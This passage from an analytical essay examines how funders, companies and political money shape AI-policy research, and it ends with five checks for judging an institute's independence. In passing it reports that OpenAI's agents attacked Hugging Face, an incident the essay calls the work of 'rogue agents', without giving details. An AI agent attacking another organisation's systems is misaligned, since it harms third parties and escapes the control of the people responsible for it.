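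It is harder to establish whether this drew attention away from present harms. Biden's executive order, signed the same month, had separate sections on civil rights, workers and privacy. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act against sexual images published without consent, including fakes made with AI, but it had still not passed a licensing law. These examples don't rule out displacement, because Congress might have done more about present harms if it had heard less about extinction. A critic could support that claim by finding a bill or hearing on present harms that a committee dropped to make room for one on catastrophic risk.

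Two ethics specialists were more concerned about the arrangement itself. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was backing them. Horizon replied that it had become independent of Open Philanthropy, but did not tell Politico what share of its funding Open Philanthropy still provided.

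Politico also obtained an email Jeff Alstott of RAND sent in April 2023, six months before the executive order RAND helped to draft. He attached a detailed licensing proposal, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the document was not final. That is a normal reason for discretion, but opponents of licensing could not respond to a proposal they had not seen.

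### Whether the advice helps the leading companies

Raji and Venkatasubramanian also thought licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals. Both companies had ties to the funder, Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

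Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that rules for the most advanced models put costs on companies that already have vast resources and exempt start-ups building less dangerous systems. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into his philanthropy.

Who is right depends on the details of the rule. If every AI company had to buy a $5 million licence, one with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $10 million would spend half. If the rule applied only to the largest models, the small company would pay nothing. AI companies disagreed about licensing in 2023. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for it, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

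Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2024), gave a fuller defence a year later in *lukeprog's Quick takes*. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's grantees often disagree with one another, sometimes back nearly opposite policies, and regularly propose rules that almost all the leading AI companies oppose. He said hundreds of grantees disagreed with Open Philanthropy's fundamental premises about catastrophic risk. When readers doubted that grantees often criticised AI companies, Muehlhauser posted a sample of criticism. A reader noticed that some of it came from Vox's Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy had never funded, and Muehlhauser corrected the list. The remaining examples show that grantees can criticise the companies, but a hand-picked sample can't show how many kept quiet.

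Muehlhauser also conceded that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He added that Open Philanthropy recommended such groups to other donors, and that good candidates were harder to find than money. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, disagreed. He estimated that Good Ventures made about 95% of the grants that Open Philanthropy influenced, and thought that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could prevent a group from getting a grant. Muehlhauser rejected the 95% estimate, particularly for AI policy.

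If Habryka is right, institutes may adjust their work without instruction from donors. A director who expects a donor to dislike a conservative partner can choose a different partner without putting the reason in writing. An evaluator could look for this by asking former staff which projects the institute considered and dropped.

The political objections continued after the change of president. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Open Philanthropy of buying a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that leaders across the political spectrum recognise the risks, and that the organisation also supports nonpartisan work on AI's benefits.

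### The Stanford Review's allegation of coordination

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. It blamed people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied many of AI safety's donors and researchers.

The Stanford Review's allegation links several events of that summer through common donors, former employers, accounts on the same forum, a marriage and old flatmates. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for a slower pace. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. In August METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the attack. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic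 on 8 September, and four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown. The Stanford Review quotes no message between the groups and no reply from the people it names.

Most of these connections would exist even if no one had coordinated. Suppose eight in ten AI safety groups receive money from one of two funders (an invented figure). Three groups picked at random would all have money from these funders about half the time. Finding this pattern is therefore at most about twice as likely if the groups are coordinating as if they are not, so an evaluator who first thought coordination was 30% likely should raise that to only about 46%. The flatmates and forum accounts add little evidence because they also reflect how small the field is.

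There is much better evidence that people prepared the publicity for Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his statement from an account that was less than a week old. Three advocates shared the post within 15 minutes. In a Wall Street Journal profile, carried by Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon says he decided on his own to leave and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community.

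How much professional help Coxon had is disputed. When Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties, he answered, "Not at all." The news site Pirate Wires then reported that a communications firm called DEY. had been working with him, citing two people with direct knowledge and an email of 9 September in which the firm tried to book him an interview. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) reports that the firm had also arranged for interviews with Nate Soares to run at the same time. Coxon told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation before posting, but that afterwards he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post. The email is dated the day after the post, so it doesn't show when the firm's work began. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill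 Us All'* points out that the Pirate Wires report does not show that he invented his warnings.

There is very little evidence that funders directed the Anthropic researcher who resigned. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that he received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022, four years before he resigned. The newsletter amuse on X's *Follow the Power* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for 2025, including $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, whose staff were among the first to share his post. Its author argues that these groups are not independent because the fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, also led an early investment in Anthropic. But the author concedes that "no document shows Tallinn directing a post".

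Other facts fit badly with a plan covering the whole summer. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood to study the attack. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, and neither needed a grant from the network's donors. The groups also disagreed about legislation. The Stanford Review lists Representative Jay Obernolte's Frontier Act as a sign of the campaign and notes that he received donations from Anthropic. But after Obernolte and Lori Trahan presented an earlier AI bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht describes that group as connected to Public First, a political network that Anthropic funds.

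Two days after the resignation, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about AI, offered a different explanation in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026). In his account, earlier warnings had little effect, but by September the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's advances in mathematics had made people more receptive to them. This explanation is compatible with a prepared launch. Good publicity can explain why several news outlets had the story within two days, but advocates had publicised similar warnings for years without frightening Congress.

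If advocates did plan the launch, they have a stronger claim to have influenced Congress that month than any institute that only answered calls from Congress. A funder should therefore be as careful about accepting the claim that they planned it from an advocate who wants credit as from a critic who wants to assign blame.

### Schmidt Futures, companies and governments

Venkatasubramanian compared Open Philanthropy's network to one built by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Winters (2022) described Schmidt's network in *Playing Both Sides*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group. Citing another Politico investigation, he wrote that Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while Aidinoff worked in the White House science office, where he later became chief of staff. Other staff had similar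 arrangements. The office's lawyers urged one employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended much more federal spending on AI. Its members included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon. Schmidt had invested in Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the military, and in several other AI companies. The commission withheld all 38 pages of his financial disclosure from the public. It opened its meetings and records only after the privacy group sued and a court ordered it to.

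Winters has good evidence that Schmidt's money helped determine who worked in the science office, and that the commission gave industry a prominent voice, but he gives no example of Schmidt telling an official or a commissioner what to write. Schmidt's financial conflict is more direct than Moskovitz's, because Schmidt could profit from the spending his commission recommended. But the commission's claim that it had "inspired hundreds of bills" needs the same checks as any institute's, since many members of Congress already wanted to compete with China.

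Companies can influence policy research by funding it and in many other ways. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin, Edinburgh, Delft and Carnegie Mellon identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to serve companies' interests. University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that the researchers looked for these patterns in news articles about large international AI events and found methods like those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation* (2026) calls the result a significant threat to the rule of law. The study provides a useful list of things to look for, but news coverage can't reveal how often company money changes a report's conclusion. Measuring that would require comparing reports on the same question by authors with and without company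 funding.

At least one gift did not prevent a finding that was inconvenient for the funder. NVIDIA gave money to CSET in 2025. In September 2026, CSET concluded that signals were the cheapest way to check a chip's location, while NVIDIA's trade association was calling requirements for such checks untested.

A government client can control research more openly, because its contract sets the question and it may classify the results. Readers of RAND's federal work should ask whether the agency that commissioned it could have stopped publication. CNAS and CSIS take money from defence contractors. CNAS says that it accepts funds only for purposes that fit its mission, but a contractor can still fund a researcher who already sincerely favours more spending on military AI. If a report recommends buying a product, readers should check whether the manufacturer is on the donor list.

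Donors who oppose regulation have conflicts too. The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (May 2026) examined President Trump's 13-member council of science advisers and found only one scientist. The others were technology executives and investors, including Sacks, who disclosed 449 AI investments when he entered government. Trump chose the members, so he did not need to dictate their advice. The project campaigns against corporate influence, but anyone can check the membership and the disclosures.

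Money can also make a view look more widely held than it is. Tom's Hardware reported on an automated news site linked to the super PAC associated with OpenAI. The site had published 94 articles since late December, and Encode AI's general counsel received loaded questions from a made-up reporter. The investigation came from the head of an AI safety group who opposes the super PAC. Even so, a reader researching public opinion on AI could easily have counted the site's articles as independent support.

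### Political money and newly rich employees

Charities cannot legally support political candidates, but their donors can. In 2026, donors on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on the midterm elections, mostly through super PACs. These committees can spend unlimited amounts on election advertising but must name their donors.

The largest, Leading the Future, has received money from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, among others. Its Democratic arm intervened in 15 primaries, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* It spent millions opposing Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on safety disclosures by AI developers, and he lost. Public First Action, which supports regulation and received $40 million from Anthropic in 2026, backed Bores through an affiliate.

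The side that asks AI companies for transparency disclosed less about its own donors than the opposing side did. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported in April that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Anthropic had by then given the group $20 million on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million came from other donors, whom the group did not name. Leading the Future, on the opposing side, named all the donors to its super PAC, but it also funds an advocacy group that does not name its donors.

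This spending may make it harder for institutes to appear nonpartisan, even if they take no part in it. After the advertisements against Trahan, a congressional aide might wonder whether turning down a safety institute's briefing could lead to advertisements against their own boss. Another might refuse the briefing because the institute's donors had supported an opponent. This effect is plausible but has not yet been measured. An institute could measure it by comparing how often offices accepted its briefings before and after a related committee spent money in their races.

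The next source of money is the staff of the AI companies. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), the CEO, Alexander Berger, discusses an outside estimate that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, the total would be nearly $40 billion, though only part would go to AI. Coefficient Giving already depends less on Moskovitz than it did. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025.

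More donors may reduce Moskovitz's influence but tie institutes more closely to the companies they study. Suppose an employee with $20 million in Anthropic shares gives an institute $1 million a year. If the institute proposes a rule that would lower the share price by 5%, the donor could lose as much as a year's gift. Some employees would accept that. The 1,300 who signed the July letter asked for a slowdown that could lower the value of their shares, and Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested. But the institute may not know in advance which donors would mind the loss.

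Existing rules may not cover gifts from AI company employees and major shareholders. IAPS accepts no money from for-profit organisations, but that rule alone would not exclude a gift from an Anthropic employee who had just sold shares. An institute could name every donor who works for an AI company or holds much of its stock, and cap the share of its budget that these donors provide.

Falling share prices would create another problem. Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents, had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that if such grants come to depend on AI shares, a crash would cut the budget for checking AI companies just when the need might be greatest. Berger answers that government moves too slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. He told Smith that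 his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

Leicht worries more about uniformity. Only a few advocacy groups in Washington can absorb large sums quickly, and he thinks most of them share the strategy of rejecting compromises now and waiting for a better law. Donors who prefer a compromise have almost nobody to fund. Leicht liked the bill these groups opposed, so he has a stake in the argument. Even so, a donor who wants independent advice should probably support some institutes that irritate the largest groups.

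### Five checks before relying on a report

A reader can check most institutes in about an hour, using their donor lists, tax filings and past publications. The table applies five checks to CSET and to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Schmidt and two colleagues founded to continue the work of the AI commission. The SCSP entries describe it as it was in 2022, when Winters wrote about it.

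| Check | CSET | SCSP |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the money comes from one funder? | Almost all from Open Philanthropy until at least 2023; the 2025 list names many donors but gives no shares | Schmidt's family fund pays for it; share not stated |
| Who could profit from the advice? | Moskovitz through Anthropic, though he has pledged the returns; Google, Apple and NVIDIA as donors | Schmidt, through investments in military and other AI companies |
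| Does the institute disclose its funders? | Yes, by size of gift for 2025 | It names its main funder; the earlier commission withheld Schmidt's financial disclosure |
| Can it publish unwelcome results? | It says so; the grant agreements would show whether this is guaranteed | A contract would prove little, because the funder is also a founder |
| Has it disagreed with the funder? | Yes, at least in part | Winters gives no example, and its blog attacked protective regulation of AI |

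Besides the finding that was awkward for NVIDIA, CSET's record of disagreement includes a milder case involving Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser has listed the export controls on chips and chip-making equipment among the arguable examples of concrete progress against the worst AI risks. A CSET researcher told a congressional commission in 2025 that the controls would do little to slow China's military modernisation. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns AI risk and the other weapons, but an institute that simply repeated its funder's views would probably have left out the researcher's statement.

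CSET does better on these checks, mainly because its funder does not run it and its researchers have published inconvenient results. The checks help a reader decide where to spend time, but they don't show that every CSET report is sound or that every SCSP report is biased. CSET's study of Chinese military purchasing rests on procurement documents, so a reader who distrusts the donors can check a sample of the contracts. If SCSP recommends more spending on military AI, a reader should look for the same recommendation from someone with no ownership stake in a company that could win the work.
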